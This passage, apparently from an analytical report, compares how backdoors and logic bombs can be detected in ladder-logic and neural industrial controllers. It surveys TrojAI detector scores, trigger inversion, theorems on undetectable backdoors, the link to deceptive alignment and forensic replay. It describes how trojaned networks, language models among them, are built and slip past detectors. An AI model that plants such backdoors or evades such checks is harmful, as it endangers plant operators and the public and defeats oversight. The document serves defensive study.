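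They also tested five versions of one logic bomb, four of them with a disguised trigger condition. A simple search for suspicious patterns, which they wrote as a stand-in for tools like PLC-Defuser, flagged only the undisguised version. The full analysis flagged all five. This is encouraging for defenders, but five versions of one bomb is a narrow test, and researchers wrote all the malicious programs in these studies. Nobody has published a detection rate for harmful logic that real intruders left in a plant.

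Dantas and colleagues found that earlier checkers of ladder diagrams ignored the contents of reusable modules, which contained the logic bombs in the first set. The checkers therefore treated the malicious and legitimate programs as essentially identical. An engineer who compares a program's rungs without opening its modules makes the same mistake.

A more basic limit is that somebody has to write the right requirement for nearly every check. The software has a built-in test for programs that get stuck and never finish a scan, but if nobody has specified the maximum dose of a treatment chemical, a program that exceeds it will pass. The frequency check similarly needs a model of the process and a limit on the peak. Many plants may have neither in a usable form, and a mandate that required only readable controllers would not provide either.

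## How well backdoors in neural controllers can be found

Software can search a ladder program for forbidden states, and an engineer can read the rungs that lead to them. Premise 4 is that defenders have no equally good way to examine a neural controller. The hardest case is a backdoor planted during training. Every stored copy of the weights may contain the backdoor, so comparing hashes would not reveal it, and defenders would have to judge the weights without a clean copy.

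Researchers have two main methods for finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, and trigger inversion searches for the input that would set it off. The largest test of both was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Reese and colleagues summarise it in their final report, dated January 2026.

### Weight analysis

To use weight analysis on the tank's 81-number controller, a defender would first train a few hundred versions of it in simulation and plant backdoors in half of them. They would then calculate a few statistics for each version, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and label each set of statistics by whether that version has a backdoor. Next, they would train an ordinary classifier on this labelled data. Given the same statistics for the suspect controller, the classifier would estimate the probability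 that it has a backdoor.

The method is fast and doesn't require running the suspect network. It works because a backdoor must override the network's normal response, which in a small network takes fairly large changes to individual weights. In a larger network, many small changes can add up to the same effect, and Reese and colleagues found that detection generally got worse as networks grew. They expect detection to be hardest in a large network with a simple task, because it has a lot of spare capacity. Some plant controllers could fit that description. A purchasing rule that capped the size of neural controllers might therefore make backdoors easier to detect without making the controllers legible.

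Comparing controllers is also difficult because the order of a network's units is arbitrary. The tank's controller has sixteen units, and swapping any two of them, along with their weights, changes the file without changing any pump speed. The units can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so the fifth weight in one version may not correspond to the fifth weight in another. The largest weight in a layer is the same in any order, which is one reason to use such statistics. Another solution is to sort the weights by size before comparing them.

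TrojAI mostly rated detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On one set of small image-recognition networks, sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would give an investigator only a probability. It would not show what sets off the backdoor or what the controller would then do.

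### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can supply that evidence. Suppose a defender wants to know whether some trigger makes a network that recognises road signs report a speed limit. The defender starts with photographs of other signs. Software calculates which tiny pixel changes would make the answer "speed limit" more likely, applies the same changes to all the photographs, and repeats. Making a clean network report every sign as a speed limit usually takes large changes. If one small patch is enough, it may well be a trigger. The defender then repeats the search for the other possible answers, since an attacker could have chosen any of them.

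All this takes far more computing than weight analysis. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes to check each network, while several existing tools needed about 50 hours on average. A tool designed for that kind of network cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

People may also struggle to recognise a trigger even after software has recovered it. In a 2024 contest, 100 survey participants tried to identify triggers that software had recovered from an image network, choosing from eight options for each. A TrojAI group came second, and on average about 45% of participants correctly identified each of 12 triggers it recovered, with a range of 3% to 92%. A trigger recovered from a plant controller would be a set of readings, such as a level, a flow and a set point, which an engineer should find easier to interpret than a distorted image.

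### Detector scores in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. Teams developed detectors using labelled examples and submitted them to NIST, which ran them on networks the teams had not seen. TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished network from a supplier and cannot inspect how it was trained. A water utility that bought a neural controller would often be in the same position.

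Reese and colleagues give scores for both approaches on five tasks:

| Network's task | AUC, weight analysis | Best AUC, trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Crossing a simple maze | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a randomised maze | 0.95 | 1.00 |

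Both approaches did very well on Android apps and much worse on network traffic, although both tasks involve recognising malware. Scores also varied with the method, from 0.67 to 0.99 across different forms of weight analysis on networks that detect malicious PDF files. A plant operator could not easily tell in advance how well a given detector would work on the plant's own controller.

The maze results are the most relevant to control. About a tenth of the TrojAI networks were agents trained by reinforcement learning, like the controller for the two laboratory tanks. In the mazes, an agent sees the squares in front of it and must reach a goal without stepping into lava. A backdoored agent does this until its trigger appears, then heads for the lava. In the randomised maze, the trigger could occur naturally, which is more realistic for an attacker who can't alter the signal between a sensor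 and the network.

One team's detector for these agents measured how much an agent's choices changed when what it saw changed slightly, without reconstructing the trigger. In a clean agent, seeing lava on a square made a move there less likely. In the backdoored agent that Reese and colleagues use as an illustration, seeing lava had no such effect, even though the trigger was absent. The team trained a classifier on these responses, and it scored 0.99 on the simple maze and 0.98 on the randomised one without retuning.

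Those scores are good evidence against a strong version of premise 4, because they show that a backdoor in a learned agent can leave clear traces in its ordinary behaviour. But the agents chose from only a few moves in two similar mazes, and the team could learn from agents it already knew to be clean or backdoored.

TrojAI also included a task much closer to plant control, in which a simulated robot reads distances and continuously sets the speed of its two wheels. The backdoored versions drove toward an obstacle instead of a target. The programme produced 240 networks for this task, but its main score tables for weight analysis and trigger inversion do not include them.

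### Clean networks that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A network that nobody has tampered with can learn a mistaken shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign that a picture shows a cow. An attacker may be able to exploit the shortcut just like a planted trigger, and a detector may flag it as one. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

A plant would also want to find weaknesses that arise naturally in training, since a controller that malfunctions is dangerous whatever the cause. But if investigators mistook one of these weaknesses for a backdoor, the plant might wrongly accuse its supplier of sabotage.

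A detector with a high AUC can also produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 plant controllers have a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 55 controllers, of which about 50 would be clean. These figures are invented, but the share of backdoored controllers in real plants is surely far below the half that TrojAI used. A flag is more likely to be correct after an incident, when investigators already have a reason to suspect a particular controller.

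### Detecting a backdoor in a one-off controller

Weight analysis needs many examples, but a plant may have only one controller of its kind. For the simple maze, TrojAI gave teams 238 labelled agents that did the same task as the ones in the test. A classifier trained on them learns how backdoored maze agents differ from clean ones. A controller for chemical dosing would have different inputs, layers and normal weights, so the classifier would have no basis for telling whether an unusual weight came from a backdoor or from the dosing task.

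Within the programme, NIST took detectors from three rounds of image networks and ran each on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well on their own round but poorly on both others, even though all three rounds involved classifying images. Another team's detectors carried over better as the programme went on. Moving a technique to a different type of AI, such as from images to language, took the teams significant work.

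Results were more encouraging for small networks that classify pictures of clothing. With sorted weights, a backdoor detector needed only 20 example networks to score above 0.95. Scores reached 0.99 even when the triggers in the test differed from those in the examples. So a defender may not need to have hundreds of examples or know the trigger, if the examples have the same design and task as the suspect network.

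A plant with a good simulator could train its own example controllers. If training one took an hour, a single computer could train 238 in about ten days. A supplier that sold the same design to many plants could do this once for all of them. Someone would still have to choose which kinds of backdoor to plant, and the resulting detector might miss other kinds.

Reese and colleagues say detection was significantly easier when teams knew which clean network a suspect one had started from, because they could subtract one set of weights from the other and analyse only the changes. This gives plant operators another reason to keep known-good copies of a controller's weights, even if nobody can interpret them. These copies would help less with a controller that keeps learning after installation.

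### A backdoored robot controller

Research on backdoors in learned agents began with games. TrojDRL (2020) planted backdoors in agents that played Atari games, and BackdooRL (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) did the same in two-player games. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) tested a more practical kind of controller, using a simulated two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and regularly returns to a charging station.

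The robot's neural controller, which contained about 100,000 numbers, learned to imitate a formula with two gains. It followed the route slightly less accurately than the formula, with a total error of 57.8 compared with 54.8. A legible controller was therefore available for this task and worked at least as well. Younesi and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity, so this result is weak evidence about processes that PID handles badly.

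They then added a second, much smaller network that could change the wheel speeds. In one simulation, the robot stopped just short of its charging point, and in another it suddenly sped up as it approached. The rest of the time it drove almost normally. On a scale where 1 is the largest change the added network was trained to make, the network's average effect was at least 0.90 when the trigger was present and about 0.03 or less when it wasn't.

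Younesi and colleagues note that an attacker could achieve something similar with an explicit rule, but they consider this "easier to detect through code auditing due to its explicit malicious logic". Wang, Javed and colleagues made the same judgement about their game-playing agents. This agreement gives premise 4 some support, but neither group tested the claim on human auditors, and Younesi and colleagues did not run any backdoor detectors on their network.

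Defenders may have better options than the study suggests. The attack added a component to the control software without changing the original weights. Reese and colleagues consider changes to a network's structure relatively easy to find, because a buyer can compare the delivered design with the expected one. If the plant had a known-good copy of the complete software from before the change, the hashes of the two versions would also differ.

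A defender could also compare the neural controller with the formula it was trained to imitate. The controller has five inputs, so testing every combination of 100 values per input would take ten billion runs, which a computer doing a million runs a second would finish in less than three hours. Younesi and colleagues describe the trigger conditions as difficult to test for exhaustively, which is certainly true when driving a robot around a shop but much less so when running its network on a computer. Whether the comparison found a backdoor would depend on how closely the test values were spaced.

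Younesi and colleagues also warn that people could mistake the sudden acceleration for a "freak accident" caused by something like a sensor error. In that case, perhaps nobody would examine the controller, legible or not.

### Detection when the output is a number

Neural Cleanse, an early and influential form of trigger inversion, looks for a small change that makes a classifier give many inputs the same label. Younesi and colleagues point out that this method suits robot controllers poorly because they have no labels. A controller might set a pump to any speed from 0 to 100%, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, such as types of road sign.

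A good controller also has to respond strongly to some changes in its inputs. If the level reading in the tank falls from 60 gallons to 45, the pump should speed up a lot, whatever it was doing before. A search for input changes that reliably produce a high pump speed would therefore find this correct response. To recognise a harmful response, the software would need information about which speeds are wrong at which levels.

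Another TrojAI method has a similar problem. It adds up the weights leading to each label in the network's last layer and checks whether one total is much larger than the rest, because a backdoor often has to make the network output a single label for almost any input. The tank's controller has only one output, so there is no other total to compare.

A backdoor can also cause harm through a series of commands that each look reasonable, and a detector that examines outputs one at a time would miss it. Running the pump at 80% for one second is harmless at almost any level, but doing so for ten minutes could overflow the tank. The crashes in *BADControl* also came from a sequence of responses.

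*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for backdoors without using labels. In two-player games, it searches for opponent actions that make an agent's reward collapse over the following steps. A plant's defenders could similarly search a simulator for conditions in which the controller's performance suddenly becomes much worse. This method suits continuous outputs and takes time into account, but it needs an accurate simulator and a clear measure of good performance, which is much like the written requirement needed to verify a ladder program.

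*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) examined a network's internal activations while it played the Atari game Breakout. The backdoor triggers blended into the game but still produced distinctive activation patterns, which a simple classifier trained on clean play could flag. A plant could use this approach without any backdoored examples and get a warning as the backdoor became active. But a rare, legitimate plant condition might also produce unfamiliar patterns, and so set off a false alarm when operators most needed the controller.

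Attackers do not need access to training, either. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), Vyas and colleagues describe a backdoor they added to finished Atari agents without any training data. It evaded two leading defences. Because this kind of tampering alters finished weights, a clean version existed first. If the plant's supplier kept a copy, comparing hashes would expose the change even though the specialised detectors had failed.

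None of these detection experiments used an industrial controller; they used games, simulated robots, and networks that process images, text or computer files. Reese and colleagues warn that a backdoor in a system used in energy production could cause catastrophic power outages, but none of TrojAI's 27 sets of networks came from a power station or any other plant. Detectors that analyse network layers might need adapting for the learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, which use a different kind of model.

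### A backdoor in grid fault detection

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) come closer to critical infrastructure, although the network they studied detects faults and does not control anything. It analyses data from a standard simulated electricity distribution grid with 123 connection points and reports voltages that are too high or too low. By tampering with part of its training data, they could often make it classify a fault as normal operation.

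On data without the trigger, the tampering reduced the network's accuracy only from 87% to 84%. A utility would probably not notice the drop, because it would have no clean network to compare it with, and even the clean network was wrong 13% of the time. Jean and Kuniyilh left testing defences to future work, so their results do not show how hard the backdoor would be to detect.

Like the process monitors that Walita and colleagues studied, this network would fall outside a mandate that applied only to controllers.

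### Removing a backdoor

Once defenders have found a backdoor, they still need a controller they can use. TrojAI scored attempts at repair by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the backdoor's success rate removed × share of normal accuracy kept

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 18% afterwards, so the repair has removed 80% of its success rate. If the network has kept 95% of its normal accuracy, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A pump controller with that score would still be dangerous, because it might make a new decision every second, and a trigger that works 18% of the time could then succeed within a few seconds.

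The best repairs did better than this on image networks. One method that corrects the network's internal values as it runs scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the weights. On large language models, the best fidelity on the leaderboard was also about 0.52. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem. They also regard backdoors in large language models as unsolved, despite perfect detection scores in a round that tested only 12 of them.

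Plants may be able to replace a backdoored controller instead of repairing it. TrojAI worked on repair because large models are often too valuable to throw away, but a small controller can be cheap to replace. Engineers could train a new one in a simulator they trusted, or return the process to PID control if PID can handle it. If an attacker had tampered with the plant's records, engineers would have to find clean data before retraining, or the new controller might learn the same backdoor.

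### Neural controllers and ladder logic compared

In their best results, detectors for neural agents seem about as good as the software that checks ladder logic, which missed about half of the malicious programs in its hardest test. None of these studies ran both kinds of detector on the same tampering in the same plant, so we can't tell from their scores which controllers are safer.

The methods differ more clearly in what defenders have to provide and what they get back. A ladder logic checker needs a written requirement and can return a sequence of inputs that violates it, which an engineer can trace to the condition that needs fixing. Weight analysis usually needs a collection of similar networks, some with backdoors, and returns a probability that the network being tested has one. Trigger inversion can return an input that causes harm, but an engineer can't trace that harm to a single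 weight.

Premise 4 is therefore most convincing for a one-off neural controller with many inputs and no trusted earlier copy. It is weaker for a controller with few inputs, because defenders can test it almost exhaustively, and for a design sold to hundreds of plants, because the supplier can afford to train the examples. Better detectors could weaken it further, although theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors would escape any practical test.

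## What theory says about which controllers can be checked

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Theorists have since identified kinds of program that defenders can check efficiently, but these do not match the legible ones exactly.

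### Backdoors that escape every efficient test

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a customer who pays a company to train a network. The network is as accurate as the customer asked for, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the network's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Their theorem has two versions, which differ in what the customer can examine.

In the black-box version, the customer can only feed in inputs and observe the answers. This version covers any network that sorts inputs into categories, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Even a customer who ran the clean and backdoored networks side by side could not find an input on which they differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who opens the network's file, and a plant with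 a clean copy could compare hashes. The black-box version mainly shows that test results alone are not enough reason to accept a neural controller.

In the white-box version, the customer cannot detect the tampering even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. This version covers far fewer networks, only those with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company tampers only with those random weights. The proof assumes that certain well-studied problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

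A customer with no clean copy to compare against could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training.

Random features of this kind are a standard way to speed up kernel methods, the family that includes the learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. This connection does not mean the theorem applies to those controllers, because the theorem covers only classifiers trained in one particular way.

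*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to networks with many layers. The weights of backdoored and clean networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. A controller with this backdoor might respond to a full tank much as it does to a half-empty one.

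The theorem requires a first layer that randomly compresses many inputs into far fewer numbers. The tank's network expands three inputs into sixteen numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For n inputs compressed to m numbers, the gap between the two distributions is roughly √(m/n). If a controller reduced 480 sensor readings to 48 numbers, the gap would be about 0.3, ignoring constants, so the theorem would not rule out a useful detector.

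| Result | What the defender has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Inputs and answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights, training data and random numbers | One hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems, or a problem about random graphs, are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | Deep networks with a compressing random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems for keeping others from using the backdoor |

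In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for already-trained image classifiers, and they urge defenders to work on neutralising backdoors without finding them.

These theorems imply that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor in the right kind of network. They do not imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and the best TrojAI detectors caught nearly all the backdoored maze agents. Still, the worst case matters more in security than in most fields because attackers choose their methods. Bogdanov and colleagues also got a basic version of an undetectable backdoor working on pictures of clothing.

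The cryptographic guarantees also concern how the difficulty of detecting tampering grows with network size, so they have little bearing on a network as small as the tank's, which defenders can test almost exhaustively.

### Backdoors that enter through the training data

An intruder who can only tamper with a plant's logs has much less control than a supplier who delivers the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference matters. Its theorem covers backdoors that enter a network only through labels, the answers attached to the examples it learns from.

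The attacker used labelled examples to train a network that recognises triggers. A defender with as many examples, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. If the rule behind the triggers were too hard to learn this way, the attacker's network could not have learned it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models. The attack worked when the rule was learnable, but defenders with 10,000 trigger examples could then classify 85% to 93% of new inputs correctly. When the rule was cryptographically hard, defenders could only guess, but the attack also failed.

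For a plant, the difficulty would be getting the trigger examples. Investigators might take some from incident records, but one incident may supply only a handful, and Kaneko's defenders did no better than chance with ten. An existing trigger inversion tool produced good enough examples for fairly simple triggers but mostly failed on the most complex ones. The result is also about identifying what triggers a backdoor, which is a separate problem from detecting one.

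### A game about suspicious inputs

Defenders may not need to judge a whole network in advance. They could instead ask, each time the controller receives an input, whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function that answers yes or no, and decides how likely each input is.
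2. Chance picks the trigger from those inputs.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but can differ from the original on only a tiny share of inputs, ε.
4. A coin toss gives the defender either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.

The defender sees the whole function, the input and the answer, and can collect the function's answers to more random inputs. The defender wins by accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored function, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. Guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if one strategy almost always wins, whatever the attacker does. Both functions must come from the same class, so an attacker who starts with a small decision tree can't replace it with something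 more complicated.

The trigger is chosen at random because the defender would have no hope against an attacker who could choose it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, explains that such an attacker would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell the original from the backdoored version. A real attacker does choose the trigger, so this is probably the rule that fits plants worst.

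A defender with unlimited computing power can train several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers. The defender rejects if the models' majority vote on the input differs from the suspect function's answer. The defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination of yes and no. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. For classes that a computer can learn efficiently, a version of this defence is also efficient.

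Detection fails for general circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates. Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that an efficient defender does barely better than chance, even when given the backdoor's trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider earlier backdoors based on such obfuscation far from practical.

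ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A ladder program is also a circuit within each scan cycle, so this supports premise 4 less than it seems to. The program's conditions combine through AND, OR and NOT, and one rung's result can feed many others. An attacker could therefore write a scrambled circuit in ladder logic with every rung in normal notation. A mandate would exclude that program only if it let buyers refuse programs that nobody can follow. This is another argument for a size limit, but a weak one for requiring ladder logic as such.

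A single rung is simpler because each intermediate result is used in only one place. Logicians call such an expression a formula, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defenders can efficiently protect large formulas. In one of their examples, a formula gives a wrong answer on just one input, although every gate in it receives only common combinations of signals. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent, simpler form exposes the odd part. Software that simplified rungs before an engineer read them might help for the same reason.

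### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are much easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that if every combination of yes/no inputs is equally likely, a defender only has to count the distinct inputs the tree checks before reaching its answer, and reject the combination if there are too many. This takes about as long as running the tree once.

In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has an even chance of going either way at each question. It therefore reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and any deeper leaf with even lower probability. At most 1,000 leaves are that deep, so the chance of reaching one of them is at most 1,000/2²⁰, about 0.1%. Rejecting every input that reaches depth 20 therefore raises a false alarm on at most one ordinary input in a thousand.

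The defence also has to reject the trigger. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and a leaf at depth b in the backdoored tree. The two paths together ask about at most a + b different inputs. Any combination of inputs that matches the trigger on all of them reaches the same two leaves, where the trees give different answers. So

share of inputs on which the trees differ ≥ 1/2^(a + b)

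If that share must be less than one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. The trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, so a is below 20 with probability at least 99.9%. In that case b is at least 21, and the defender rejects the trigger.

The one-in-a-trillion limit comes from the paper's very demanding condition that ε be less than (δ/s)², where δ is the error rate, here 0.001, and s is the number of leaves. If a backdoor changed one input in a million, a and b would only need to add up to 20, so the trigger could reach a leaf at depth 10 in both trees, which is normal for a tree of this size. Random testing is more useful against a backdoor that common. Three million random inputs would include at least one affected input about 95% of the time, and testers could catch the wrong answer by checking it against a written requirement.

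This defence doesn't require anyone to read the tree. The 10,000-leaf dosing tree described earlier is too big to be legible, but if its inputs met the theorem's conditions, the same defence would work with a threshold of 24 questions. No path through an evenly balanced tree of that size has more than 14 questions, so a clean one would raise no false alarms. The defence relies on the tree's structure showing how rare each path is, and a rule could require that property without requiring legibility.

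### How far the tree result applies to plants

Plant readings are not uniformly random. A tank that stays near its set point produces similar readings all day, and a tree that makes fine distinctions in that range could send ordinary readings to deep leaves. A defender could use plant records to measure how often the controller reaches each leaf, instead of relying on depth.

That would fix the false alarms but not the proof, which also needs the inputs to be independent of one another. The tank's sensors are not independent, because the high one should never be wet while the low one is dry. With dependent inputs, a frequently reached leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree may almost never be reached by the same input. The backdoored tree could then differ from the original very rarely without using a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist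 for non-uniform inputs, but they have not proved it.

Even under ideal conditions, a 0.1% false alarm rate may be too high. At one decision a second, that rate produces about 86 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example of the process monitors.

The defence also does not show that a program is free of backdoors, because a tree can run for years without a warning and still contain one that nobody has triggered. The warning comes only when the trigger arrives, so the plant needs a safe fallback ready, such as a simpler controller or a shutdown. After an incident, investigators could run the recorded readings through the tree and examine the paths that the plant had rarely used first.

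The game also judges inputs one at a time, so it leaves out backdoors like those in *BADControl*.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present methods that neutralise a backdoor without establishing whether one exists. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods need only the network's answers, not its weights. The network must be accurate on most inputs, which a defender can check with a modest number of samples. The security assumption is that the correct answers for the process being controlled follow a fairly simple pattern.

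The simplest pattern is a straight line. Suppose the correct pump speed, in percent, is 4 × (60 − level), but a backdoored network outputs 100% instead of 40% at exactly 50 gallons. The defender's software ignores the network's output at 50 gallons and computes the speed from its outputs at two random levels. If the network outputs 24% at 54 gallons and 12% at 57, the line through those points gives 40% at 50. The software repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs don't change the result.

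Small errors grow when the software extends the line. In the basic version for n inputs, the network's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept. With the tank's three inputs, getting the pump speed right to within 3 percentage points would require a network that is usually accurate to within 0.05 percentage points. Errors grow much more for curved responses, and with ten inputs and a cubic curve they could grow by a factor of roughly 700,000, ignoring constant factors.

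Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when the correct answers depend on only a few inputs or are close to those of a shallow decision tree. This method also assumes that inputs are uniformly random.

If the correct response is that simple, an engineer could probably have written a legible controller instead. These guarantees are weak or missing for processes like wastewater acidity, where the case for neural controllers is strongest.

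The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors describes a defence that allows more complicated responses, as long as they are smooth. The defender adds small random changes to the input, runs the network several times and averages the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the random changes are much larger than the alteration that activates it, but an attacker who expects the defence can plan for it. In the tank example, averaging over a wide range of levels would also blur the cutoff at 90 gallons.

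All of these methods need to improve on training a new network, which Goldwasser and colleagues use as the baseline. They could save considerable effort for a large model, but a small controller is easy to retrain.

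## What each kind of controller leaves for investigators after an incident

Retraining a suspect neural network or reloading a suspect ladder program may get a plant running again, but it can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In *Tools, Techniques, and Methodologies*, a 2018 survey of forensics for industrial control systems, Awad, Beztchi and colleagues point out that collecting evidence interferes with the more urgent job of restoring power or water. Investigators often have to work with whatever evidence survives the restoration, and this differs between rule-based and neural controllers.

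### Noticing that something went wrong

In most real attacks on PLCs, the first reported sign was a physical effect, a lost connection or a message from the intruders. Operators of a plant with a neural controller would see the same signs, so the type of controller makes little difference here. It matters more whether the plant recorded the controller's inputs and commands.

Many plants have a historian, a database in the control centre that records measurements and the state of the system (Forensic Focus, *Automated Control Logic Forensics In Industrial Control Systems*). Investigators can feed the recorded inputs to a known-good copy of the controller and compare its commands with the recorded ones. Suppose the tank's historian shows the pump at 100% with the water at 90 gallons, while the stored weights give 0% for the same inputs. If the commands match until Tuesday night and differ from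 Wednesday morning onward, investigators also know when the mismatch began. The same replay works for a ladder program in a simulator.

A replay needs every input the controller used. For the tank's network, those inputs include S, the sum of past errors, and for the rung they include whether the pump was already running. The historian can also record too slowly for a replay. If a PLC completes a scan every 10 milliseconds and the historian records one value a second, the record misses 99 scans out of 100. Storage is less of an obstacle. At one four-byte reading per channel per second, the 480 channels of the Drayton Valley pilot would fill about 60 GB a year.

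*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) warns that replay is unreliable for AI systems whose outputs are partly random or whose suppliers update them without telling customers. A small controller with fixed weights should have neither problem, because the same inputs always give the same command. A controller that keeps learning is harder to replay unless the plant saved the weights in use at the time of the incident. Neither replay nor attestation will reveal a problem if the readings themselves were false.

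### Confirming that the controller changed

Investigators can compare a running controller with a known-good copy equally easily whether it is a program or a set of weights, but extracting the running version from the device can be hard. Awad and colleagues note that many industrial devices run customised operating systems, on which standard forensic tools may not work.

In *Memory forensic analysis of a programmable logic controller in industrial control systems*, Rais, Awad and colleagues (2022) tested what an investigator could recover from one common PLC, an Allen-Bradley model from Rockwell Automation. They attached a debugger to a test port on the circuit board and copied the memory directly, so they did not have to rely on the PLC's own software for an accurate copy of the program. The memory contained the running firmware, the compiled control program and the state of every input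 and output.

This would be very good evidence of the altered tank rung. The investigator could see that the running program lacked `NOT high` and that the PLC was commanding the pump to run, whatever the operator display had shown. The copy also contained the firmware from both permanent storage and working memory. Comparing both versions with the vendor's original could expose a change like Triton's, which affected only the one in working memory.

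Rais and colleagues found no published description of how the PLC arranges its memory, so they loaded a series of test programs with distinctive names and values and looked for what changed. This took a lot of work because a control program may occupy only a few kilobytes among hundreds of megabytes that change constantly. They identified 22 data structures, and their software passed all 50 tests, but it works for only one PLC model. To support other models, researchers would have to repeat much of this work with a spare PLC of each.

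The software also translates only true-or-false instructions back into human-readable form. It could reproduce the tank's rung, but a PID calculation would probably stay in binary. So a controller that is legible on the engineering workstation may be only partly legible when investigators recover it from memory. In 2025, George Mason University's *PLC Forensic Toolset for Industrial Control Systems* still described PLC memory forensics as something its project would make possible.

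An investigator who compares only firmware hashes can raise a false alarm. The PLC that Rais and colleagues studied keeps a backup of its firmware on a memory card, and that backup differed from the vendor's file in its padding and in one four-byte value. Nobody had tampered with it. The PLC makes those changes whenever it stores a backup.

A neural controller may be easier for investigators to copy if it runs on an ordinary server, as the Drayton Valley software does. Awad and colleagues say existing forensic tools handle control-centre computers well, because these mostly run Windows or Linux. A small neural network running on a PLC would be as hard to extract as a ladder program.

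### How much to believe an alarm

If nobody has a clean copy of the controller, investigators have to use a detector that examines only the suspect controller. Most of its alarms will be false if few controllers have been altered, as the earlier example of rare backdoors showed.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of tampered controllers and 5% of clean ones. If a company runs it on 2,000 controllers, 10 of which an intruder has altered, the detector will raise about 109 alarms, and only 9 of them (about 1 in 12) will be real.

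Suppose the company runs the same detector on a single controller after an incident, when investigators think tampering is as likely as not. In 200 such cases, the detector would raise an alarm in 90 of the 100 with tampering and 5 of the 100 without it. An alarm therefore raises the probability of tampering from 50% to 90/95, or about 95%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 10%.

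Both results follow from one formula:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) = odds before × 18

Investigators have to judge the starting odds of tampering, and they can get them badly wrong, as they may have done after the first Triton shutdown. If they think an incident is almost certainly mechanical and give tampering a 5% chance, the same alarm raises that chance only to about 49%. Running the detector again would add little, since it would probably repeat any mistake.

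These rates are invented, and the formula applies equally to a detector for ladder logic. But investigators are more likely to need it for a neural controller, because with a ladder program they can also read the logic that caused the alarm.

### Locating the change

Comparing two versions of a ladder program gives a list of changed rungs. Engineers will have made some of these changes for legitimate reasons, and investigators can ask them what those reasons were.

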